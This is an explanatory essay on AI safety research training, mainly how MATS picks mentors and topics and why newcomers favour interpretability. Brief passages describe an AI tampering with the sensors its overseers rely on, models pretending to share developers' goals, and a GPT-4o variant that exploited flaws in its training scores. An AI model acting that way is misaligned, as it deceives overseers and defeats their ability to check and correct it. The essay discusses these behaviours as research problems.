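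In the research phase, Nanda meets each pair of trainees for an hour and a half a week. With four pairs, that is six hours a week, or 72 hours over the whole phase, for eight trainees and about four papers. The median MATS trainee in the winter of 2023–24 reported two hours a week of communication with a mentor. At that rate, a mentor seeing eight trainees separately would need 16 hours a week. This comparison overstates the time saved, because Nanda also answers messages between meetings, but working in pairs clearly saves mentors time.

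People who leave after the course also benefit from it. In summer 2025, five found other mentors at MATS, and Nanda helped eight to ten turn their two-week projects into papers. These people had already passed a difficult test, though, so an average beginner probably wouldn't do as well.

Some of the work has moved from the mentor to the applicants. Nanda's test takes 12 hours, so every hundred people he rejects have done about 1,200 hours of unpaid work. He argues that they learn from it, and some rejected applicants have told him that it persuaded them to pursue research. Stipends cost far more than computing. In 2023, AI Safety Support, the nonprofit that then funded stipends for MATS trainees, gave 24 participants $4,800 each, or about $115,000 in total. Even if every pair had spent $100 on computing, the total for all 15 pairs would have been $1,500.

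### How a quick result can be wrong

An experiment that takes seconds can still produce a misleading answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes several mistakes that are easy to make even when the code runs correctly.

A patch that breaks the model can look like a success. In the corrupted run, the model strongly prefers "John". Suppose a patch leaves the model unable to tell the names apart, so it gives them equal logits. The logit difference rises from −3.55 to 0, and the patch scores 3.55 / 7.10 = 0.5, as if it had restored half of the correct behaviour. The student can catch this by checking the two logits separately to see whether "Mary" went up or "John" merely came down.

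The direction of the patch also matters. The tutorial copies clean activations into the corrupted run, which shows whether a component is enough to restore the answer. The example with Anna and Tom copied corrupted activations into the clean run, which shows whether the model needs the component. This second method misses two heads that can each do a job alone, because breaking either one changes nothing. If the job needs both heads, the first method misses them, because restoring only one changes nothing. Even specialists can confuse the two directions. A figure caption in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, seems to reverse them.

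Wang and colleagues found backup heads of this kind in GPT-2 small. They normally do little, but start to copy the name when the usual heads are disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on another model in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, disabling a head that normally adds 3 to the logit difference would make it seem to add only 0.9. The beginner's tutorial, which Nanda says skimps on rigour, finds the broad outline of the circuit but misses the backup heads.

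Patching also finds only the parts of the model that respond to the difference between the two sentences. Both of the student's sentences need a name at the end, so her experiment won't find the components that detect the need for a name. The choice of measure can also make the model look better at the task. GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time in Wang and colleagues' test. But it is right only about 80% of the time in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, probably because that test also counts answers such as "the" or "them" as mistakes.

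Wang and colleagues went much further than the tutorial. They identified 26 heads in seven groups, traced how the heads affect each other, and tested whether the circuit could do the task alone and whether it was missing anything. The circuit still failed the hardest of these tests. A student who has reproduced their main result in an afternoon may not realize how much work it took, or how much the paper left unexplained.

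### Larger models and cheaper alternatives

It's unclear how much of what researchers learn from GPT-2 small is true of the models that worry them. Some of the heads that detect the repeated name also continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text. Nanda suggests in the tutorial that larger models may reuse their parts in this way even more, which would make them harder to understand. By 2025 he was telling applicants that he was fairly pessimistic about reverse-engineering networks completely. The skills researchers learn on GPT-2 small might still transfer to larger models even if the findings don't.

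The experiment also takes far more computation on larger models. An open model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 heads in each layer has 5,120 heads to test, and each forward pass takes more than 500 times as much arithmetic as in GPT-2 small. Testing every head would therefore take about 20,000 times as much arithmetic, and the model wouldn't fit on most single GPUs. Researchers have faster approximations for models of this size, but these introduce errors. Outsiders can't run the experiment at all on many frontier models, because the developers don't release the parameters.

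Other AI safety subjects have become easier to start. A student can now test a strong model through its developer's API or download a capable open one, and a coding agent can write much of the software for her experiment. Nanda strongly recommends that his applicants use language models for coding and writing. These tools make interpretability easier too, but they probably narrow the gap between it and other subjects, because good libraries and worked examples were among interpretability's main advantages. For example, a student working on evaluations once had to build her own testing software, but can now ask an agent for a first version.

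These assistants make mistakes that a beginner may not notice. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a description by OpenAI's GPT-5 of the indirect-object circuit. The description is mostly right, but it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. It also describes the middle heads as suppressing the repeated name's logit, whereas Wang and colleagues found that these heads stop later heads from attending to that name. A student could repeat this explanation without running the experiment that would correct it.

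Teaching materials for other subjects have improved too. ARENA's second round, in 2023, covered neural networks, transformers and mechanistic interpretability, reinforcement learning and large-scale training, but ARENA did not list evaluations as a topic. It has since added a week on evaluations, and the May 2026 round had new material on alignment science.

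## How mentors and funders set the mix of topics

Low costs let a mentor like Nanda teach a large group, but someone still has to give him the places and pay for them. At MATS, most of this allocation and funding happens before anyone picks a trainee. Newcomers' interests matter too, since a topic nobody wanted would have no applicants, but funders, staff and mentors control the mix of topics more directly.

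### From the budget to the trainees

A cohort gets its topics in four steps. Funders set the budget, which limits how many trainees the program can support. The program chooses mentors, then gives each a number of places. Finally, the mentors choose their trainees. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues explain that MATS starts with the mentors mainly because they are the best judges of who could contribute to their projects.

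If trainees work on their mentor's agenda, the agenda's share of the cohort is

share = (its mentors × its average places per mentor) / all places

Suppose a cohort has 20 mentors with three places each, and five of the mentors work on interpretability. Interpretability then has 15 of the 60 places, or 25%. If the program gives one popular interpretability mentor ten places, and takes the extra seven from mentors in other fields, interpretability has 22 places, or 37%. Then a donor pays for 20 more places. The interpretability mentors have no time for more trainees, so all 20 go to other fields. Interpretability still has five mentors and 22 trainees, but its share falls to 27.5% of the 80 places.

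In the winter of 2023–24, MATS couldn't afford all the trainees its mentors wanted, so its executives compared how much each mentor would gain from one more trainee, up to a maximum the mentor had set. An experienced mentor's fourth trainee might take priority over a less experienced mentor's first, which might in turn take priority over the experienced mentor's eighth. The number of trainees each mentor got therefore depended on the executives' opinion of the mentor as well as on how many trainees the mentor could handle.

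MATS and the nonprofit that funded it cut trainees' stipends from $40 to $30 an hour that winter. MATS estimated that this made room for about 18 more trainees in a cohort of 63.

Mentors' choices among applicants probably affect who gets in much more than the mix of topics. That winter, individual mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants. An interpretability mentor with four places would normally end up with four people working on interpretability, however strict the selection.

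MATS has since changed this last step. The summer 2026 cohort was the first for which MATS reviewed applications centrally before the streams ranked applicants. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, applicants also rank the streams, and MATS uses both sets of rankings to decide on offers. Applicants' preferences can therefore affect which stream they join, but only among the streams on offer.

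### Twelve advisors and 87 would-be mentors

Until 2024, MATS's executives chose the mentors themselves. They asked how much a research agenda might reduce the risk of catastrophe, what experts they trusted thought of it, and whether it was worth exploring even if it was unlikely to succeed. They also considered each candidate's experience and what they would do without MATS's support.

Finally, Rocket and colleagues worried that supporting too many mentors with one style of research might "unintentionally steer" AI safety as a whole, because MATS was so large relative to the field. One cohort of about 60 people equaled 12% of the field's roughly 500 technical researchers, and MATS was running two cohorts a year.

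For its winter 2024–25 program, MATS received applications from 87 prospective mentors, who together wanted about 223 trainees. MATS expected to have only 80 places, so the choice of mentors largely determined the mix of topics.

MATS brought in an advisory board to help evaluate candidate mentors. It listed about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30, and ended up with the 12 who were available. They came from safety nonprofits, AI companies, policy think tanks and grant-making organizations. Each advisor rated candidates from 1 to 10, mostly in the fields they knew, and could suggest how many trainees a candidate should have. The median candidate had four reviewers.

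MATS generally accepted candidates with an average rating of at least 7. It also accepted some rated between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly because it suspected its advisors might be biased. It set the size of each group using the advisors' ratings and recommendations, as well as feedback from earlier trainees and research managers on returning mentors.

MATS made some exceptions to the rules. It added one prominent researcher who had expressed interest late. When some mentors took fewer trainees than MATS had offered them, it gave places to other mentors and to people on its waiting list, but still ended up with 77 trainees instead of 80.

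| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Trainees | Trainees per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |

(The agency track covers how AI agents behave, interact and can be aligned with one another. The applicants in the table add up to 86, one short of MATS's total.)

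Interpretability had the most candidates and the lowest acceptance rate. MATS had already decided to reduce the subject's share, and the advisors may also have rated its candidates lower. The published figures don't separate these two explanations. A shortage of sympathetic advisors is unlikely to be the reason, because six of the 12 worked on some kind of interpretability.

The interpretability mentors who got in had the largest groups. They were 18% of the mentors but had 23% of the trainees. If every mentor had taken the average number, about two, interpretability would have had 14 trainees instead of 18. Governance mentors had smaller groups than average, with 16% of the mentors and 10% of the trainees.

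MATS selects advisors, who help select mentors, who select trainees, who often select their own projects. MATS calls this a "chain of trust". Its staff can't be experts in every branch of AI safety, so they rely on people who know each branch better and hope funders will trust the result.

If MATS's advisors underrate an agenda, it gets fewer mentors, and nobody later in the process can do much about it, because mentors choose trainees only for their own groups. Ratings are especially hard to compare across fields, because interpretability researchers presumably did much of the rating of interpretability candidates, and governance researchers much of the rating of governance candidates. If one group was stricter, a cut-off of 7 would have favored the other group's field even if the candidates were equally good. MATS took account of advisors' confidence and conflicts of interest, but did not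 mention correcting for strict or generous raters.

One reader objected that the summary statistics were too vague for outsiders to judge the process, and asked MATS to name its advisors. MATS initially declined, comparing them to anonymous peer reviewers, but later named the ten who agreed. They include Nanda and Lee Sharkey, who mentor in interpretability at MATS, and Buck Shlegeris and Ethan Perez, who mentor in oversight and control. MATS disregarded any ratings that advisors gave themselves, but some of the people choosing the mentors were established mentors, who might favor research like their own.

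Competition to become a mentor continued after that winter. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, 115 people applied to mentor in the next cohort, which had 57 mentors and 98 trainees.

### How funders influence the topics

Rocket and colleagues write that MATS's funding is "somewhat determined by funders' enthusiasm for the mentors in that program", so funders can influence the mix of topics without asking for a particular one. If two prospective mentors are equally good but funders are excited about only one, choosing that one may bring in enough money for extra trainees. This gives MATS some reason to consider funders' preferences when it selects mentors.

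It's unclear how much this helped interpretability. MATS hasn't published how enthusiastic its funders were about each mentor, and Rocket and colleagues describe funding as only a secondary reason for choosing mentors first. Another commenter on the retrospective claimed, without giving figures, that funders had strongly favored the kind of research AI companies do, and that this had shaped the pool of people MATS recruits from. Interpretability would fit that description, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have interpretability teams.

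Funders also influence selection at other stages. Some of the 12 advisors who helped rate the mentors worked at grant-making organizations. MATS chose the mentors and the mentors chose the trainees, but the Long-Term Future Fund, a separate funder that often supports individual researchers, helped decide whose research would continue. At the end of the winter 2023–24 program, 42 trainees applied to it for money to continue their projects, and it funded 30.

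Funders can change the field's mix of topics by supporting a program with different interests, as Kidd has done. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, he describes about half of the technical research at MATS as basic, which for him includes interpretability and evaluations, and the other half as applied. PIBBSS supported more speculative work that might matter if the main approaches failed. Kidd thought that MATS had the better mix overall, but that PIBBSS usefully added to what MATS and the AI companies already supported.

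Completely new research directions may be harder to fund. In a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, host Nathan Labenz recalled Kidd saying earlier that funders preferred established directions to completely new ones. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving had recently done very well at supporting new ideas, including PIBBSS. If funders did prefer established directions in earlier years, that would have helped interpretability compete with untested ideas, but not with evaluations or control, which were also becoming established.

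### Why governance mentors were harder to find

MATS started looking for governance mentors well before it had many. In the winter of 2022–23, it supported Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo and offered support to several others, but neither Ngo nor Kokotajlo took trainees beyond the preliminary training. In summer 2023, it approached seven governance and strategy researchers, and only one was interested. It tried again the following winter, with little success.

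Before the summer of 2024, MATS contacted 25 researchers in governance, policy and national security and asked them to tell their colleagues. Seven people expressed interest. MATS had four governance mentors that summer, or six counting two who worked mainly on aligning AI with human values.

Kidd thought other programs were part of the reason, since governance researchers who wanted to mentor could already do so through GovAI, RAND, ERA and several other organizations. He also suspected that some didn't want to be associated with MATS. MATS had "alignment" in its name and was based in Berkeley, with ties to communities there that many people in government might regard as odd or partisan.

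The way MATS spends money made the shortage matter more. Rocket and colleagues explain that MATS concentrates on improving the next cohort and is unlikely to save much money for a later one when it could support another trainee now. If a governance researcher was busy until the following summer, the place would probably go to someone available in the winter. Over several cohorts, this favors whichever field has the most people ready to mentor.

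In 2024, interpretability was the most popular way into philanthropically funded AI safety training. Cheap experiments and existing tools made its beginners relatively easy to supervise. This mattered because, in the winter of 2023–24, 95% of mentors said that time spent on another trainee would be taken from their own projects. Mentors lose less time if the trainee's project also advances their research, and a small experiment on a model's internals can do this in ten weeks.

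Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that governance research is harder to do well, and that the practical step that should follow from it is often less clear. He added that researchers with a particular governance agenda usually disagree, and with good reason. His view might help explain why MATS's advisors rated governance candidates relatively low, but it doesn't show that those ratings were right.

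### Trainees who become mentors

Some interpretability mentors started out as MATS trainees. Arthur Conmy, for example, went through the program himself and has also worked at Redwood Research and Google DeepMind (MATS, *Arthur Conmy*). He also interviews people from Nanda's preliminary course whom Nanda doesn't have room for, so a newcomer whom Nanda trains but doesn't select can still end up working on interpretability with a former trainee.

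Jesse Hoogland was similarly a trainee before he became a mentor in the winter of 2023–24. He leads Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training. Kidd also named Paul Riechers of Simplex as both a MATS alumnus and one of its interpretability mentors.

Former trainees also become mentors in fields other than interpretability. Marius Hobbhahn, a former trainee, leads Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior. He told MATS that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the program. He has since become a mentor in evaluations, and he was one of the 12 advisors who rated other mentors. Former trainees can therefore influence the mix of topics by rating mentors, even if they don't take trainees.

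These four prominent examples aren't enough to estimate how often trainees return as mentors, but it seems to be uncommon. By early 2026, MATS had 446 former trainees and had worked with more than 100 mentors. Even if 50 of those mentors had been trainees, only about one former trainee in nine would have become a mentor.

Trainees who return as mentors also don't automatically increase their field's share. Suppose 30 people train in interpretability and 10 in governance, and one in ten of each group later becomes a mentor. Interpretability gains three mentors and governance gains one, so the ratio stays at three to one. Interpretability's lead would grow only if its trainees returned more often than others or took on larger groups. If one in five of them returned, the ratio of new mentors would be six to one.

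The effect was probably stronger when MATS had few mentors to choose from. In the winter of 2024–25, it rejected 17 of the 24 people who wanted to mentor in interpretability. Another former trainee among those candidates would have increased the competition but not necessarily created another place. A field such as governance had more to gain from each trainee who returned, at least while MATS was struggling to find mentors for it.

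### Did MATS choose its topics, or did it lack mentors?

Kidd debated this question with Akash, who worked in AI policy, in the comments on the winter retrospective. The debate began with a survey of 23 trainees, who had most wanted to meet Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI at the program's career fair. Kidd suggested that most of the cohort worked on subjects in which those companies had leading teams. Akash replied that the cohort's interests depended on whom MATS selected and were "not an immutable characteristic of the world".

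Akash thought MATS gave interpretability too much weight and governance too little. He said he would move MATS closer to ERA's governance-heavy mix, but acknowledged that his own job might bias him.

Kidd listed MATS's attempts to recruit governance researchers and concluded that "available mentors are clearly a limiting constraint". He said money wasn't the problem, at least for that summer. If more strong governance mentors appeared, MATS would expand that part of the program. If ERA closed, MATS would try to support many of its mentors.

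Both men could be right, because a shortage of mentors can limit which topics MATS offers, and those topics can still determine who applies and what they work on. MATS's own choices, such as its location and whom it approached, may also have caused some of the shortage. Kidd seems to have partly accepted this, since he said MATS was considering programs with weaker ties to the Berkeley communities.

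Until early 2024, MATS kept asking governance researchers to mentor and few agreed, which fits Kidd's explanation well. The explanation fits less well after that, because MATS no longer lacked willing mentors. For the winter of 2024–25, 15 people applied to mentor in governance, and MATS accepted six, who had only eight trainees between them.

By January 2026, Kidd was giving a different main explanation, telling The Cognitive Revolution that a committee of 20 to 40 experts had the most influence on which topics MATS supported, and that it had tended to rate governance researchers relatively low. Governance's share had stayed about the same for two years. He also said MATS had never felt a need to go beyond the committee's recommendations on governance, because other programs specialized in it.

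That account is much closer to Akash's position, because it attributes the mix to a selection process that MATS designed. That doesn't make the process wrong. Kidd could still argue that good governance mentors were scarce even if enough people were willing to mentor, and that it was sensible to leave governance to specialists.

The ratings of the nine governance candidates whom MATS rejected would help settle this. If nearly all were below 5, MATS did lack candidates whom its advisors thought strong. If several were between 5 and 7, MATS could have accepted them under its own rule for diverse research but chose not to. It would also help to know how many trainees the six accepted mentors had asked for, since a total of only eight would mean that the mentors set the limit themselves, while a total of 20 would mean that MATS set it.

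Testing whether MATS shapes its trainees' interests would require different data. Researchers could compare trainees with the roughly 63 applicants MATS put on a waiting list in summer 2026, matching people who began with similar interests and qualifications, and see what both groups were working on two years later. If only the trainees had moved towards their mentors' subjects, the program probably changed their direction. If both groups had ended up in the same subjects, MATS mostly selected people who were already going there.

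Even this comparison would miss people who never applied. Someone who wants to work on governance may look at MATS's list of mentors and apply to GovAI instead, so the interests of MATS's applicants partly reflect its earlier choices of mentors. A survey of students finishing an introductory AI safety course, before they had looked at any list of mentors, would better show what newcomers want.

In autumn 2026, MATS also ran its first tracks in biosecurity and in founding and field-building. If strong mentors who had never applied before came forward once those tracks existed, that would support Akash's view that the program has more control over its mix of topics than the list of available mentors suggests. Kidd's view would gain support if MATS had to approach dozens of people to find a few mentors, as it did with governance.

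## Whether newcomers choose interpretability for its appeal or its impact

In 2024, interpretability was the most common research interest among people applying to MATS. Some critics in AI safety suspect that newcomers choose it because it is elegant, resembles natural science and gives quick results, and that they work out afterwards how it might prevent a catastrophe.

The complaint combines the claims that newcomers choose interpretability for its appeal, that people who choose it for this reason care less about safety, and that their work is less useful as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a student can enjoy taking networks apart and also be badly frightened of AI, and someone with no interest in safety can still discover something that safety researchers need. There is fairly good evidence that appeal matters, but almost none on whether interpretability trainees care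 less about safety than others. The argument about usefulness depends mostly on what one thinks of interpretability itself.

### What draws people in

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie used interpretability in his AI safety classes because students found it engaging. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), he admits that he went into the field himself "without asking too many questions", while looking for a way to reuse his background in mathematics and machine learning. At three ML4Good bootcamps in a row, all the students started out interested in interpretability, and he came to regret steering so many people towards it. He once followed a talk on the risks of AI with a presentation on interpretability, and then struggled to answer when asked what the point of interpretability was.

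An organizer who supported AI Safety Camp teams has a similar regret. In a comment on an article in Transformer, a publication about AI, the organizer recalls supporting a surge of interpretability teams in 2021 because the research seemed cool. The organizer thinks it "nerdsniped many", meaning that it drew in clever people with a puzzle they couldn't resist.

Some of the field's leading writers encourage this attraction. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, ended an informal note on the goals of mechanistic interpretability with a section on beauty and curiosity, which Segerie compares to a hymn. The note also has a section on how the research fits into safety.

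People who work on interpretability, or are thinking about it, give mixed reasons. In the comments on Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, one junior researcher defends the subject as much closer to a natural science, one that will progress over time and be useful for alignment. That defense combines appeal and impact, and it is hard to tell which came first. Another reader, writing in 2025, had been thinking seriously about interpretability since mid-2023. This reader's biggest early influences were Olah's writings and a podcast with Nanda, and the third was probably Segerie's essay, which the reader valued as an opposing view. A third commenter was considering more interpretability work and read the essay for arguments against it, but found them mostly unconvincing. At least these last two looked for reasons to stop, though people who comment on a long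 critical essay are hardly typical newcomers.

It is easier to count how many newcomers choose interpretability than to learn why they do. Segerie reports that 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA in June 2023 were on interpretability, and that Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. Some participants may have picked something they could finish, since a hackathon is short and a first interpretability experiment takes an afternoon.

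The organizer of that ARENA round gave another explanation in the comments. The final projects were meant for practising engineering and teamwork and didn't have to be about safety. Participants moved towards interpretability because they had spent a lot of time around people doing interesting work in it, and because it suited beginners who wanted to try research. When ARENA asked how their views had changed, some participants had become more positive about mechanistic interpretability and others more negative, but their views of technical safety research as a whole had improved much more consistently. If that is typical, the appeal of interpretability may bring people into AI safety without keeping them in interpretability. This account is not neutral, because the organizer then joined Nanda's group at MATS.

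Newcomers may also choose interpretability for less flattering reasons than its elegance, such as its prestige or their own career plans. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that is otherwise very critical of the state of alignment research, calls mechanistic interpretability "probably the most broadly respected direction in the field", and a newcomer might reasonably copy the people everyone respects. Akash, who argued with Kidd about MATS's mix of topics, suspected that people wanted to join the leading AI companies because of the research there, and also chose that research because they wanted to join the companies.

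Others attribute interpretability's popularity to a lack of good alternatives. One reply to Segerie's essay argues that so many people work on interpretability mainly because they can't see anything equally promising, and that a good case for another subject would do more to change this than criticism. Another reply calls interpretability almost the only thing junior researchers can productively work on.

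MATS has not published data that could settle how common each motive is. It asked applicants which subjects interested them, but the published results don't include their reasons. It also asked former trainees the smallest stipend they would have accepted. The average answer was $2,160 a month, less than half of the $4,800 that trainees received in the winter of 2023–24, and 35% would have come without a stipend. The stipend was probably not the main attraction. But someone who finds neural networks fascinating and someone who thinks they could kill everyone might both work for very little, so the answers don't distinguish curiosity from concern.

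### Wentworth's streetlight

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that most of his field works on problems where researchers can make progress instead of the ones that might decide whether humanity survives. He thinks they are making the same mistake as the man in the old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. He gives two explanations, only one of which involves anyone's motives.

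He imagines two graduates, Alice and Bob, who enter the field through a program such as MATS. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, realizes she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob has small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. They can see he is making progress on something, but it is much harder to measure whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely.

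This kind of selection can change a field quickly. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. Each year, 30% of the first group and 80% of the second have enough to show for their work to continue. After two years, four or five people are still working on hard problems and 32 on easy ones. Almost nine in ten of those remaining work on easy problems, although only half started there. (The rates are invented, but any large gap between them has a similar effect.)

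Alice and Bob could be equally worried about AI. Wentworth also accepts that the easy problems might be the right ones, since selection would favor them either way. His first explanation therefore doesn't support the claim that people who do tractable research care less about safety.

His second explanation is closer to the complaint. Carol, who is also interested in eliciting latent knowledge, notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so that they would never learn that anything had gone wrong. She briefly wonders whether a solution could work without reliable sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to an easier problem. Wentworth calls this flinching and thinks the justification comes later. Carol might say that the full problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, or that her work will help with near-term AI systems, which can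 then solve the rest. He thinks that most often she never considers the question, because the people around her act as if her work is useful.

This is psychologically plausible but very hard to test. According to Wentworth, someone who loses one justification will promptly find another, so an outsider can't tell a good reason from a rationalization. Carol may be right that the easier problem is a useful step. Wentworth also assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong things, because arguing the point properly would take hundreds of pages.

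Readers disagreed about whether anyone really flinches from the hard problems. One doubted it because researchers get credit for pointing out new difficulties. Another replied that five years earlier people had openly said that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat and have friends. The first reader remained unconvinced and estimated that about 90% of the alignment researchers this reader knew did work that looked good in terms of the main problem, but added that MATS might be very different.

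Wentworth blames recruitment for much of this. University clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, have brought in fairly ordinary science and engineering students. He would prefer people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, who he thinks can see ways into the hard problems. One physics doctoral student who replied was convinced that AI was going to kill everyone and wanted to help. The student was clearly committed, but their only lead was to apply to MATS, which seemed likely to end in the sort of research Wentworth was criticizing.

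### Does the argument apply to interpretability?

Neither of Wentworth's examples is about interpretability, but the story of Alice and Bob fits it well because beginners in interpretability get tangible results quickly. Segerie thought Wentworth's account matched the failure he himself had described in interpretability, but he was highly skeptical that recruiting physicists would fix it.

In the discussion under his post, Wentworth called most interpretability research bad, but thought the field's culture was much closer to what he wanted from alignment research. He thought the field could plausibly be on track to solve the core problems if humanity had about ten times as much time as it seems to have. People who use his essay against interpretability trainees therefore take its argument further than he did.

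Other critics apply the streetlight argument directly. In a separate exchange, one objected that interpretability researchers study today's language models and look for concepts people already understand, while putting off harder questions, such as how to recognize an idea no human has ever had. An opponent answered that someone can build a new streetlight, because few people work on interpretability and perhaps nobody has seriously tried to study some of these questions by experiment. Both descriptions could be accurate. The two sides disagree about whether researchers who start with easy questions will reach the hard ones in time.

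The main defense of tractable work is that it gives researchers feedback, which they can get from patching GPT-2 but mostly not from pure theory. One commenter on Segerie's essay extends this into a general criticism of AI safety, arguing that people in the field spend too much time reasoning backwards from the outcome they want and too little looking for questions they can answer empirically.

But an experiment gives feedback only on the question it tests. A student who learns that a particular attention head copies names still doesn't know whether this will help anyone catch a deceptive model. Some interpretability researchers have therefore proposed judging their work on tasks that stand in for real safety problems. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues against this "pragmatic" approach and says researchers should commit either to understanding models or to improving scores on such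 tasks. It concedes that understanding for its own sake is hard to sell when people expect dangerous AI soon. Carol wouldn't take part in this debate, because she avoids thinking about whether her work helps.

### How committed were MATS trainees?

In the winter of 2023–24, MATS mentors rated their trainees out of 10 for "value alignment", meaning roughly how much they wanted to reduce the risks of AI. A 5 meant a trainee was partly motivated but might switch focus entirely if the work became too inconvenient. The median trainee got 8, and 85% got 6 or more. Kidd cited these ratings in reply to the worry that trainees wanted to work at AI companies for money or status, though he thought this was plausibly true of some of them.

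One commenter objected that many of the mentors worked at those companies or closely with them, and that having made the same choice themselves, they were poor judges of whether someone else was making it for good reasons. Kidd then compared mentors at leading AI companies with the other mentors. Of the trainees rated 5 or below, 63% had a mentor at one of these companies, compared with 27% of the rest. Company mentors gave an average rating of 7.3 and rated an average of 78% of their trainees 6 or above, compared with 8.0 and 90% for other mentors.

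Company mentors gave lower ratings, whereas one might expect higher ones if they had been too generous. Kidd concluded that these mentors were stricter, that their trainees were less committed, or probably both. Someone who replied thought less committed trainees were the much more likely explanation, and guessed that company mentors would look somewhat less discerning in a fair comparison. The ratings can't show which explanation is right, because nobody outside the company mentors' group rated the same trainees. Trainees also have good reasons to seem committed in front of a mentor whose opinion may affect their funding.

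The sample is also small. The percentages fit a total of about 53 rated trainees, only eight of whom got 5 or below. Five of those eight would have had company mentors, along with 12 of the other 45. If ratings were unrelated to mentors' employers, five or more of the eight would have company mentors about 6% of the time. One strict mentor could also account for much of the gap. Nanda worked at Google DeepMind and had ten trainees that winter, so if MATS counted him as a company mentor, his group made up more than half of the roughly 17 trainees with such mentors. Kidd did not report how individual mentors rated their groups.

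More importantly, he did not break the ratings down by research topic. About 28 trainees worked on interpretability that winter. If mentors rated all of them, the share who got 6 or more could be anywhere from 71% (20 of 28), if all eight low ratings were in that group, to 100%, if all eight were in other subjects. Even the lower figure makes it hard to argue that most interpretability trainees were indifferent to safety, unless the mentors were badly wrong about them, but the complaint is usually milder than that.

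MATS could test it by publishing the ratings by topic, preferably with a second rating from someone with less stake in the research, such as a research manager. MATS could also ask applicants what evidence would make them leave their subject, and check later whether those who saw such evidence had left.

Another part of the complaint is that trainees supply the safety reason after choosing their topic. MATS partly works that way. Halfway through the winter program, every trainee had to write a plan that named a risk from AI and explained how their project would help reduce it. Former trainees graded the plans, and the median score was 76 out of 100. Nanda's trainees had started their projects before the main program began. But trainees in other subjects wrote the same kind of plan at the same stage, and Nanda's preliminary course had already included a discussion of whether mechanistic interpretability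 was useful. A reason written down that late may still be a good one, but it isn't much evidence of what the trainee cared about at the start.

### Does a researcher's motive affect the value of the work?

A trainee's motives could affect how useful her research is by influencing which questions she picks and how willing she is to drop them. Someone who loves elegant explanations may choose a tidy circuit over a messy behavior that matters more, and may keep studying it after the argument that it helps safety has failed. One reader who agreed with Segerie had met smart people stuck in aimless exploration, recording activations without knowing how to interpret them. Segerie describes a related risk of overconfidence. In his early days, he spent five hours on the mechanisms inside transformers and felt that he understood much more than he did.

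Curiosity can also be an advantage. Several of Segerie's critics argue that nobody can list the uses of a scientific discovery before making it. One asks readers to imagine Galileo trying to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Another points out that watchmakers and opticians made modern telescopes possible without caring about astronomy. On this view, a researcher who enjoys the work for its own sake may be more likely to persist through the years before it becomes useful.

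Segerie replies that this argument would justify almost any research. He wants reasons to expect results from interpretability in particular, and he wants the good it might do weighed against the harm. That seems right. The history of science is a good reason to tolerate research driven by curiosity, but it doesn't show that interpretability will produce useful results before AI systems become dangerous.

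Some interpretability research does address hard questions. One commenter's example is deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. Current models probably don't do this, but researchers disagree about why, and their explanations lead to very different plans for keeping future models safe. Looking inside today's models might show which explanations are wrong.

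In 2023, Segerie thought that detecting deception by examining a model's internals was out of reach. A reader replied in 2025 that this was no longer true, citing OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. The OpenAI researchers studied a version of GPT-4o that had learned to exploit flaws in the way its training scored it. It scored 0% misaligned on their main behavioral test, the same as the original model, but a sparse autoencoder showed more activity in a feature that the researchers associated with a toxic persona. Extra activity in one feature is only a warning sign. It doesn't prove that a model has a hidden goal, and the reader's example falls well short of reliable detection.

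A result like this is equally useful whether the person who found it was afraid of AI or just liked the puzzle. The claim that appeal-driven research is less useful therefore needs evidence about the research itself. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the best-known advocate of that claim, wrote in a later review of his own essay that some of its claims were now incorrect. He had become more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and techniques that read or change the concepts a model represents internally. He still thought that sparse autoencoders had big problems and that the essay was right about the field's priorities.

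## What trainees learn and whether it carries over to other research

The months trainees spend on interpretability might be worthwhile even if it never helps anyone stop a dangerous model. Trainees learn to run experiments on neural networks, a skill also required for research on control, oversight and evaluations.

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which Nanda leads, makes a similar argument about its own members. The team has turned to more practical safety problems after disappointing progress towards reverse-engineering whole networks. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains the change and claims that the "skills, tools and tastes" of interpretability researchers are useful well outside their traditional subject.

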